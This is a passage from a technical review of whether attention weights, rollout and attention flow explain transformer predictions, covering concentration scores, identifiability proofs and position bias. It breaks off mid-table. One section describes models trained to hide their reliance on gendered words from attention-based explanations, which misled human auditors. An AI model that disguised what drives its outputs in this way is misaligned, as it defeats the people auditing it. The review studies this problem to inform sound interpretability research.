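Next, they removed weights in ranked order until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order but often needed more than the gradient. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

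This comparison somewhat favors the gradient, because the gradient estimates how changing a weight affects the decision, which is what the test measures. But even with the better rankings, changing the decision often required removing a large share of the weights. The share was largest in recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words. Models without an encoder needed far fewer removals, and for them ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

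A row can be concentrated even when its largest weights are not essential to the decision. The ten-weight row from the earlier sections has an effective number of 1.97. Suppose its eight heaviest tokens have a value of +1, its two lightest have −1, and the model answers "yes" if the weighted average is positive. The average starts at 0.96. If we remove tokens from heaviest to lightest and rescale the remaining weights, the average reaches zero after seven removals and turns negative after eight. The effective number describes the weights correctly, but it is far lower than the number of tokens we must remove to change the answer.

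Results for BERT-type models were more favorable to attention. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) removed input tokens in order of attention weight. On average, they had to remove 25 to 55% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, before the prediction changed. On all five datasets, attention did at least as well as two methods that use input gradients.

They also trained models to give more attention to keywords. With this training, the share of tokens they had to remove on one reading task fell from 40% to 19%, without lowering the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. On news articles, the share rose from 43% to 53%. Training therefore affects how well attention identifies the necessary tokens.

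### The case for attention as one explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to the adversarial weights. First, a model computes its attention weights with trained parameters, but Jain and Wallace had searched for a new row of weights for each text separately. They hadn't shown that any one model would produce all those rows. Second, finding another explanation doesn't show that the original is false.

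Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained recurrent networks with attention fixed to be uniform, to see whether each task needed learned weights. They also copied attention weights from a trained recurrent network into a simpler model that processed each word without context. If the copied weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores on two medical tasks and two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDb.

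| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, copied from recurrent | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, copied from adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The copied weights did better than uniform ones on every task, which is good evidence that they contain information about which words matter. But uniform attention removes both the concentration and the choice of words, so the test can't separate their effects. Shuffling the copied weights would have kept the concentration and changed only which words got the large weights.

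The adversary in the last row is a complete model, trained to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{adv}}, \hat y_{\text{orig}}) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(a_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, a_{\text{orig}})$$

The total variation distance (TVD) measures how much the two predictions differ, the KL divergence measures how much the attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance between them. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. A single model can therefore produce very different weights and still predict well, although this is harder than it appeared from the text-by-text search.

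The adversary's weights were much less useful to the simple model than the original ones, except on the anemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the original weights had captured something meaningful. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that researchers can't tell whether a large divergence reflects a misleading explanation or another valid one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

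For concentration scores, the uniform baseline is the most useful of these tests. On a news dataset, replacing learned attention with uniform attention lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so any concentration in the learned weights was almost unnecessary for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded such datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

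They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. The attention weights were stable on SST but varied widely for texts predicted not to indicate diabetes. A difference in concentration between two models therefore means little unless it exceeds the variation between copies of the same model.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They chose a set of forbidden words I, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training loss:

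$$R = -\lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} a_j\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words receive no weight and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. The table shows the results for BERT with λ = 0.1. The first column gives the accuracy of a model whose input never included the forbidden words, which indicates how much the task depends on them.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention to the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
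|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | below 0.01% |

For the sentiment task, the researchers added an unrelated sentence to each review and forbade attention to any word of the review. The model still classified about 91% of the reviews correctly, with almost all its attention on the unrelated sentence. Two smaller models lost much of their accuracy on this task, so attention can't always be shifted away from the review without making predictions worse.

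There were at least two ways the models could rely on a word while giving it little attention. In a recurrent network, information about the word could move to neighboring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention weights on gendered pronouns to zero, this network still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A model without recurrence was correct about 50% of the time in the same test. In that model, the vectors of the forbidden words had instead become longer during training, which compensated for their small weights.

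Manipulating attention weights to hide what a model relies on can also mislead people. Three graduate students looked at biographies highlighted according to the attention weights of a model that used gender to predict occupation. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the normal weights and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals.

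The penalty limits only the total weight on forbidden words, so its effect on a concentration score depends on where training moves that weight. Suppose the forbidden word has the 0.70 weight in the ten-weight row. If training spreads this weight over the other nine words in proportion to their existing weights, the HHI falls from 0.507 to 0.187 and the Gini coefficient from 0.708 to 0.460. If training instead swaps the forbidden word's weight with that of an unimportant word, neither score changes. In either case, an auditor couldn't tell from the score that the model still relies on the forbidden word.

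A high concentration score can be misleading too. Pruthi and colleagues also used Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to train an adversary, which usually put nearly all its attention weight on one uninformative word, giving an HHI close to 1. The students gave these highlights 1.00, the lowest possible rating.

### Why different weights can give the same output

The experiments so far found alternative attention weights by shuffling, searching or training. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that such alternatives must exist for an attention head once a text is long enough.

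For a text of n tokens, a head's output is a weighted sum of n value vectors, each with d numbers. To keep the output the same, any changes δ to the weights must cancel out when applied to the value vectors. They must also add up to zero, so that the weights still sum to 1:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition consists of d equations, one for each number in the output, and the changes that satisfy it form the null space of the value matrix. The second condition adds one more equation. With n unknowns, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights whenever n is larger than d + 1. Softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them all positive, so infinitely many valid rows give exactly the same output.

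In BERT, d is 64. Because of the causal mask, a decoder head with d = 128 meets the condition only from the 130th token onward. Earlier rows can also have alternatives if their value vectors are linearly dependent.

A small example shows how this affects concentration scores. Five tokens have the two-dimensional value vectors A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (0, 2), D = (2, 2) and E = (1, 1). The first four are the corners of a square and E is its center. All three rows below give the output (1, 1).

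| A | B | C | D | E | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 5.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.564 | 0.461 | 2.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.760 | 0.922 | 1.08 |

The rest of the model receives the same vector in each case, so its prediction can't depend on which row of attention weights the head used. Yet the effective number of tokens ranges from five to about one.

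The range can be just as wide in long texts. By a theorem of the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory, any weighted average of vectors with d numbers is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. A head with d = 128 that spreads its attention evenly over 4,096 tokens has a Gini coefficient of 0. Some other row gives the same output using at most 129 tokens, and its Gini coefficient is at least 1 − 129/4,096, or 0.97. (Mixing in a tiny share of the original row makes every weight positive, as softmax requires.)

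But a head might not be able to produce these alternative rows, so *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition that counts only rows the head can compute from its queries and keys. With the keys fixed, a BERT head can change a row only through its query, which has 64 numbers. Keeping the output the same imposes 64 equations on those numbers, which usually leaves no continuous range of alternatives.

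A measured Gini coefficient or HHI still correctly describes the row of attention weights the head computed. But given the proof, we can't infer that the head's output required such concentrated weights.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of a row that lies in the null space. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two become less correlated as texts get longer. It also removes a peak in the middle layers' attention to the separator between sentences, which suggests that this attention had no effect on the heads' output.

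In the example, effective attention is 0 for A, 0.143 for B, C and E, and 0.286 for D, whichever row we start from. These values add up to 0.714 rather than 1, and in other cases some can be negative, so the usual formulas for concentration don't apply directly. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection whose weights add up to 1. However, effective attention depends only on the value vectors and the output, so its concentration doesn't measure how the head distributed its weights.

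### How tokens mix across layers

Even a unique row of weights would apply to positions in a layer, not to words in the text. Brunner and colleagues measured how much of the original word remains at each position by calculating the gradient of the hidden vector there with respect to every input token. They divided the length of each gradient by the sum of all the lengths, which gives each input token a share between 0 and 1.

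After BERT's first layer, a token's median contribution to its own position was 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

Mixing doesn't erase a token's identity. A linear transformation of the final hidden vectors identified 93% of the original tokens from among those in the same sentence. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) extends this to decoder models by proving that different prompts almost always lead to different final vectors. But a vector may contain information about a token that the model doesn't use for its prediction.

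Because of mixing, attention concentrated on one position can be spread over many input tokens. Suppose a head in layer 7 puts all its weight on one position in a sentence of 58 tokens, the average length in this experiment, so its HHI is 1. If the position's own token has a share of 14.4% and the others split the rest evenly, the HHI of the input shares is only 0.034, which corresponds to an effective number of about 30 tokens. That number is the upper limit for a 14.4% share, because an uneven split would lower it, and Brunner and colleagues found that nearby tokens contributed more than distant ones.

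Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, compared attention with gradient shares. They used 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens to avoid the non-uniqueness of longer attention rows. When they calculated gradients only back to the vectors entering a head, the correlation with attention was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When they went back to the input tokens, the correlation fell quickly with depth. After four layers it was below 0.5 in most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25.

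Some heads put most of their attention on BERT's separator or classification token. A concentration score would suggest that such a head relied on one or two uninformative tokens. The gradients showed that the separator had collected information from across the text, so the head was drawing on many words. Attention rollout is one attempt to account for this mixing.

Gradients are not a perfect reference either. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. The low correlation in deep layers shows that attention and gradients measure different things, but it doesn't prove that the gradients are right. The close match within individual heads makes mixing the most likely cause of the low correlation.

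### Evidence from recent decoder models

Recent work has not settled whether attention weights explain a prediction. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describes earlier attempts as inconclusive. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) warns that attention maps can show plausible linguistic patterns even when the model isn't computing the relations the patterns suggest.

Token mixing also occurs in large decoder models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and stored information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a"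 fell to 0.08.

With a weight of 0.87, the row's HHI was at least 0.76, which correctly indicated that one position dominated. But the head attended to that position because of information from another word. This single case explains why the head attended to "a", but it doesn't show how much the model's prediction depended on that position.

The same study found that heads often behave differently on varied text than on a narrow task. One head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width also connected the parts of split words and of years. An average concentration score from one kind of text may therefore not apply to another.

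In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) cite the 2019 experiments as a reason to use a gradient-based method instead of attention weights. They tested four decoder models, including Llama-3-8B, on windows of ten words. In early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30 to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all ten had mattered equally. In the final layer, the last word accounted for almost all of it.

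Gu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that nearly every head in the same Llama model sends much of its attention to the first token. The two measures can therefore both be highly concentrated, but at opposite ends of a text. The result for the final layer is unsurprising because a decoder predicts the next word from the hidden vector at the last position. That vector contains information from earlier words, so the result doesn't mean that only the last word matters.

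Researchers can also test decoder models by changing their attention weights directly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes such an experiment on GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-3.2 models. The experiment first confirms that 16 to 24% of the attention weight has moved, then checks whether the models' behavior changes as expected. The first check matters because a prediction might stay the same only because the weights hardly moved.

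Other results suggest that attention can still help identify important tokens in decoder models. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score input tokens by how consistently they receive the highest attention across layers. They report that this method is about as faithful as more complex ones and uses 22% less GPU memory and 30% less time. Because the score depends on agreement between layers, its success doesn't show that a high Gini coefficient or HHI in any one layer means the prediction depends on few tokens.

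## Attention rollout: the method, its proofs and its tests

Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices to account for how tokens mix across layers. This gives a single row of weights over the original input tokens. The weights add up to 1, so researchers can compute a Gini coefficient or an HHI from them directly. But in decoder models, the multiplication moves weight towards the first token regardless of the text, so a high score may come from the model's depth and causal mask rather than from the prompt.

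### The rollout algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed the method. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix W.
2. Mix that matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices of all L layers, with later layers on the left: P = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁.
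4. Read the row of P that belongs to the position producing the output. In a decoder this is the last token, and in a BERT-type classifier it is the classification token.

The one-half in the second step comes from a simplified model of a layer, in which an attention block receives vectors V and adds WV to them, giving (W + I)V. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so dividing by 2 makes each row sum to 1 again.

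Matrix multiplication then adds up the contributions of every path from the output position to an input token. Suppose that in the second layer the last token gives position 5 a weight of 0.4, and in the first layer position 5 gives token 2 a weight of 0.5. That path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to token 2's rollout weight, and other paths to token 2 add to it.

Rollout needs only the attention weights, and the number of steps for one row grows with the number of layers times the square of the text length. But the method relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that tokens' information mixes in exact proportion to the attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors and the feedforward networks. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. The path that carries a token's own vector through the residual connections alone therefore has a weight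 of 1/64 after six layers and about one in four billion after 32.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as pipe capacities. A maximum-flow algorithm finds how much can flow between the output position and an input token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its value is the smallest weight along it rather than the product of the weights. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity.

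Attention flow usually spreads the weight more evenly than rollout. Suppose, leaving aside the residual term, that the output position gives 0.5 to each of two middle positions, and each of these gives 0.8 to token A and 0.2 to token B. Rollout gives A 0.80 and B 0.20. In attention flow, the weights are capacities, so A can receive only 0.5 through each middle position, or 1.0 in total, while B can receive its full 0.2 through each, or 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, the flows are 0.71 and 0.29, and the HHI is 0.59 instead of 0.68.

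The effect isn't guaranteed. For example, the output position might give 0.9 of its weight to the first middle position and 0.1 to the second. If the first splits its weight 0.9 to 0.1 in favor of A, and the second splits its weight 0.9 to 0.1 against A, then A's share is 0.82 by rollout and 0.83 by flow.

Attention flow also takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema put the number of steps at d²n⁴ for d layers and n tokens, compared with dn² for rollout. For 24 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 24 million times as many steps.

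They ran the algorithm separately for each input token, so each token could use the full capacity of the network. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) instead calculates the flow to all tokens at once, and shows that the best solution is often not unique. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why. Two tokens each have a connection of capacity 0.5 to the same middle position, but only 0.5 can continue from there. One token could supply all of it, or each could supply half, so the HHI of the two shares could be anything from 0.5 to 1 for the same total flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht get a single solution by adding a penalty that grows as any flow approaches its limit. In this example, the solution must be the even split because the two tokens are symmetrical.

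Metzger and colleagues used the example to dispute an earlier claim that attention flows are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. They showed that the claim holds if each token's flow is treated as independent, but acknowledged that it is then trivially true. With or without that assumption, the payoff is the total flow of attention, so dividing it fairly does not show how much each token influenced the prediction.

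### How well rollout matched other measures of importance

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a 6-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. The model had eight heads per layer and no causal mask, and its accuracy was 96%. They scored each token's importance by blank-out, which replaces the token with an unknown-word marker and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They also calculated input gradients as a second measure of importance. The table gives rank correlations with these two measures over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means identical rankings.

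| Method | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agreed with blank-out much better than raw attention did. But raw attention from the first layer, where positions have not yet mixed, scored 0.69 against blank-out, almost as high as rollout through all six layers. Against gradients, first-layer raw attention scored 0.53 and six-layer rollout scored 0.54. The test is therefore good evidence against using raw attention from deep layers, but weak evidence that rollout improves on raw attention from the first layer.

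The methods did much worse on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that Abnar and Zuidema tested on classifying the sentiment of 100 film-review sentences. In the last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The correlations had a spread of about 0.2 between sentences, so the differences between methods are too small to mean much.

Even a high rank correlation would not validate a concentration score. Weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 have an HHI of 0.38. Squaring and rescaling them gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, with an HHI of 0.50. Both sets of weights rank the tokens in the same order, so they would have the same rank correlation with blank-out. These tests can support rollout for ranking tokens, but they don't show whether it correctly measures how unequal the tokens' influence is.

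Both tests also used encoders. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder, where later tokens are masked, rollout and flow would be biased towards the start of the text. They recommended first normalizing by the "receptive field of attention", the set of positions a token can attend to.

### A three-token decoder

A three-token example shows how strong this bias can be. If every position in a decoder spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the rows of each layer's attention matrix are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

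Without the residual term, two layers are enough to give the first token the most weight. In the second layer, the last token splits its attention equally among the three positions. The third that goes to position 1 all goes to token 1, because the first token can attend only to itself. The third that goes to position 2 splits evenly between tokens 1 and 2, and the third that goes to position 3 splits evenly among all three tokens. The first token therefore gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 0.61 of the weight, the second gets 0.28 and the third gets 0.11.

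With half mixing, the rows become (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.17, 0.17, 0.67). After L layers, the last token's rollout weights on the second and third tokens are

$$P_{32} = 2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^L - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^L\right], \qquad P_{33} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^L$$

and the first token gets the rest.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token | Gini | HHI |
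|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.251 | 0.296 | 0.134 | 0.356 |
| 6 | 0.732 | 0.180 | 0.088 | 0.429 | 0.576 |
| 12 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.624 | 0.894 |
| 24 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.665 | 0.996 |

In every layer, the last token's attention row has a Gini coefficient of 0 and an HHI of 0.333, the lowest possible values. Over 24 layers of rollout, both indices fall and then rise almost to their maximum, because the residual term at first gives the last token more weight and the causal mask then moves that weight to the first token. Two models that attend in the same way can therefore have very different rollout scores if one has more layers.

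Longer texts slow the process but don't prevent it. With 1,000 tokens, uniform attention and 24 layers of half mixing, the first token gets a rollout weight of about 0.85. The rollout weights then have an HHI above 0.7, although the last token's attention row has an HHI of 0.001 in every layer.

### The collapse theorem

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the collapse doesn't require uniform attention. Their theorem covers a network of attention layers with a causal mask and no residual connections. Let P⁽ᵗ⁾ be the product of its attention matrices up to layer t, counting from zero. For every position i, as t grows,

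$$P^{(t)}_{i1} \to 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The weight on every token but the first shrinks exponentially with depth.

The proof relies on softmax never giving a visible token zero weight. Wu and colleagues assume that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, are bounded in size. The scores then stay within a fixed range, so every visible token gets at least some minimum weight ε in every layer. If we trace weight from the output back through the layers, any weight that reaches the first token stays there. At each layer, at least a fraction ε of the remaining weight also moves there, so the share elsewhere shrinks towards zero regardless of what the tokens mean.

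If the mask instead limits each token to a fixed number of recent tokens, the weight still collapses onto the first token, but more slowly. If the mask lets every token attend to all of the first K tokens, those K tokens share the weight and the HHI need not approach 1. Wu and colleagues connect these results to attention sinks, which Gu and colleagues had observed at the same token positions.

Position encodings that give more weight to recent tokens work against the collapse. One common type, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score by m for each position of distance. Wu and colleagues find that after t layers, the rollout weight peaks at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1) from the output. With the m = 0.8 used in their experiments, the peak after 24 layers is about 19 tokens back. Each layer gives the most weight to the nearest tokens, but adding layers moves the peak towards the start of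 the sequence.

They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list, using data in which the answer was equally likely to be at any position in the list. Deeper networks favored earlier items more strongly with every position encoding tested. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the bias, but in networks much simpler than a language model.

### When a residual connection prevents collapse

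The theorem describes something that large trained models don't do. In Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, the measured influence of tokens typically has a U shape, with high values at both the start and the end of the text. To explain the difference, the researchers add a residual connection of adjustable strength:

$$R_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

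The mixing weight λ_t is the share of layer t's output that comes from attention. Setting it to 1 gives Wu and colleagues' model, and setting it to 0.5 gives Abnar and Zuidema's rollout.

Under similar conditions to the earlier theorem, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the sum of all the mixing weights as the number of layers goes to infinity. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some of its own weight and the rollout does not collapse onto the first token. If the sum is infinite, it does. For T layers, they also prove that

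$$P_{ij} \le \exp\Big(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t\Big) \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

With half mixing, the total grows by 0.5 per layer without limit, so the rollout eventually collapses. In the three-token example, 24 layers of half mixing give a total of 12. With λ = 0.1, 24 layers give a total of 2.4 and rollout weights of 0.61, 0.20 and 0.19. Five layers of half mixing give a similar total, 2.5, and similar weights of 0.66, 0.21 and 0.13.

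The theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular model's rollout collapses, because any real model has finitely many layers and so a finite total mixing. The bound for T layers applies to real depths but is very loose for long texts. With uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, ε is 0.001, and a total mixing of 12 gives an upper bound of 0.988 on the second token's weight. Researchers have to measure the mixing weights and do the multiplication to find out how far a model's rollout has moved towards the first token.

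### Measuring the mixing weights

There was already evidence that one-half is too high. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), a follow-up by Kobayashi and colleagues to their work on value-norm weighting, compared how much of an attention block's output came from other tokens with how much came from the token itself. In BERT-type models, the share from other tokens was well below 0.5.

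Herasimchyk and colleagues measure the balance from the lengths of the vectors. If r stands for the vectors entering an attention block and a for the update that attention adds, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert r + a \rVert + \lVert a \rVert - \lVert r \rVert}{2\,\lVert r + a \rVert}$$

This mixing weight is a Shapley value. It averages the length that the attention update a adds when it comes first, ‖a‖, and when it comes after the incoming vector r, ‖r + a‖ − ‖r‖, then divides by the total length, ‖r + a‖. If the incoming vector has length 10 and the update has length 1, the weight is 0.09 when they point the same way, 0.05 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposed. The weight is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, the case Abnar and Zuidema's rule assumes for every layer.

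To test the result, they compared rollout with the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to each input token. They used ten decoder models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of 256-token texts. For each of the 30 combinations of model and collection, they averaged the gradients at each position over many texts, then measured the Wasserstein distance between this profile and the rollout profile. This distance is how far weight would have to move, on average, to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

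| Model, on educational web pages | Measured mixing | Half mixing (λ = 0.5) | Attention only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MPT-7B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Mean of all 30 combinations | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A distance of 0.60 means the weight is off by about 153 positions on average, compared with 23 for a distance of 0.09. Half mixing is hardly better than leaving out the residual connection, because both methods move most of the weight to the start of the text. Measured mixing had the smallest distance in all 30 combinations.

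The result also held when the researchers replaced gradients with a version of blank-out as the reference. For the ten models on educational web pages, the mean distances were then 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. Results were more mixed for texts of 2,048 tokens. Averaged over the ten models, the distance was 0.47 for half mixing and 0.10 for measured mixing, but for BLOOM-7B1 the two were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.14.

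The formula for λ matters too. A simpler version divides the length of the attention update by the sum of the two lengths. On educational web pages, it gave a mean distance of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley version. The simpler version was worse for all five models that use rotary position encoding, the most common type today, but better for three of the five that use ALiBi, so it is harder to recommend one formula for every model.

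Herasimchyk and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by intervening on six models. They multiplied every attention update by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted, from measurements on the unchanged models, how influence would shift at the start and end of the text. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less reliable. When attention in MPT-7B was weakened, the last 26 positions were predicted to gain 8.9 percentage points of influence but gained only 1.6.

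### Why an average profile can't validate a score for one prompt

All these comparisons are between averages over many texts. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set every score that depends on content to zero, which removed the text from the calculation. Only the causal mask, the distance penalty and the measured mixing weights remained, yet the result matched the average profile of Falcon-RW-7B to within 0.03. The model's structure is therefore enough to explain where influence falls on average. Rahimi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their gradient-based profiles, which stayed stable across texts and even when they scrambled the words.

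If each prompt depends on only one token, but that token's position varies between prompts, the average profile is broad and has a low HHI even though each prompt's HHI is 1. Averaging the rows before computing the HHI can never give a higher value than averaging the prompts' HHIs, by the same argument that applies to averaging heads.

The Wasserstein distance is also insensitive to concentration because moving weight to a neighboring token adds very little to it. In a text of 256 tokens, a row with all its weight on one token (HHI of 1) could be at a distance of 0.09 from a row spread evenly over the 92 tokens around it (HHI of 0.01). The close match in position is good evidence for the measured mixing weights, but it doesn't validate a Gini coefficient or HHI computed from the rollout of a single prompt.

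### Normalizing and subtracting the bias

Several researchers have tried to correct rollout in decoders without measuring the mixing weights. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (Lin, Wang and Tang, 2024) uses rollout to find objects in images with the vision-language model CogVLM-17B. Plain rollout collapsed under the causal mask, so Lin, Wang and Tang multiplied each column of the matrix by 1 − (u − 1)/n, where u is the number of positions that can attend to the token and n is the text length. The factor is 1/n for the first token and 1 for the last.

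In the three-token example, the correction multiplies the attention weights in every layer by 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After each row is rescaled to add up to 1, uniform attention from the last token becomes 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. But after 24 layers of half mixing, the first token still has 0.976 of the weight, compared with 0.998 without the correction. As long as the first token keeps a positive weight in every layer, the correction only delays the collapse. That may be enough for finding objects, since Lin and colleagues use only the weights on image tokens, but it is not enough for a concentration score over a whole prompt.

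Metzger and colleagues require attention flow to give every input token the same score when every pipe has the same capacity. The divisor they print doesn't meet this requirement, because it simplifies to a number that is the same for every input token, so it can't change the tokens' relative scores. Even a correct divisor would only partly solve the problem, because equal capacities don't represent a model that attends evenly under a causal mask. In such a model, the attention weights are 1/2 in the second row and 1/1,000 in the thousandth.

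Subtracting one rollout map from another is more promising. Han, Hyun and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation*, used rollout with half mixing to locate objects in videos, and found that attention sinks and irrelevant regions often dominated the result. They ran the model with a question about the object, then with a request to describe the background, and subtracted the second map from the first. Weight that comes from the mask, the depth or a sink should be similar in both maps, so much of it cancels. But the method then sets negative values to zero and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 1. The output would have to be rescaled to sum to 1 before anyone could compute an HHI, and the score would describe the difference between two prompts' maps.

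### Replacing attention weights with contributions

ALTI changes what goes into the product. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start by writing the output y of an attention block as a sum of vectors, one from each token. Each vector includes the attention weight, the value vector and the layer's normalization, and the current token's vector also includes the residual connection. The contribution of token j depends on how close its vector T_j is to the output:

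$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k \rVert_1\big)}$$

The subscript 1 means that a vector's length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This reduces the influence of a few dimensions with very large values, which would dominate the Euclidean length. The contributions in each row add up to 1, and the method multiplies the matrices across layers as in rollout.

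An invented example with an output of (3, 1) shows the difference from half mixing:

| Token | Attention weight | Vector added | Half mixing | ALTI contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
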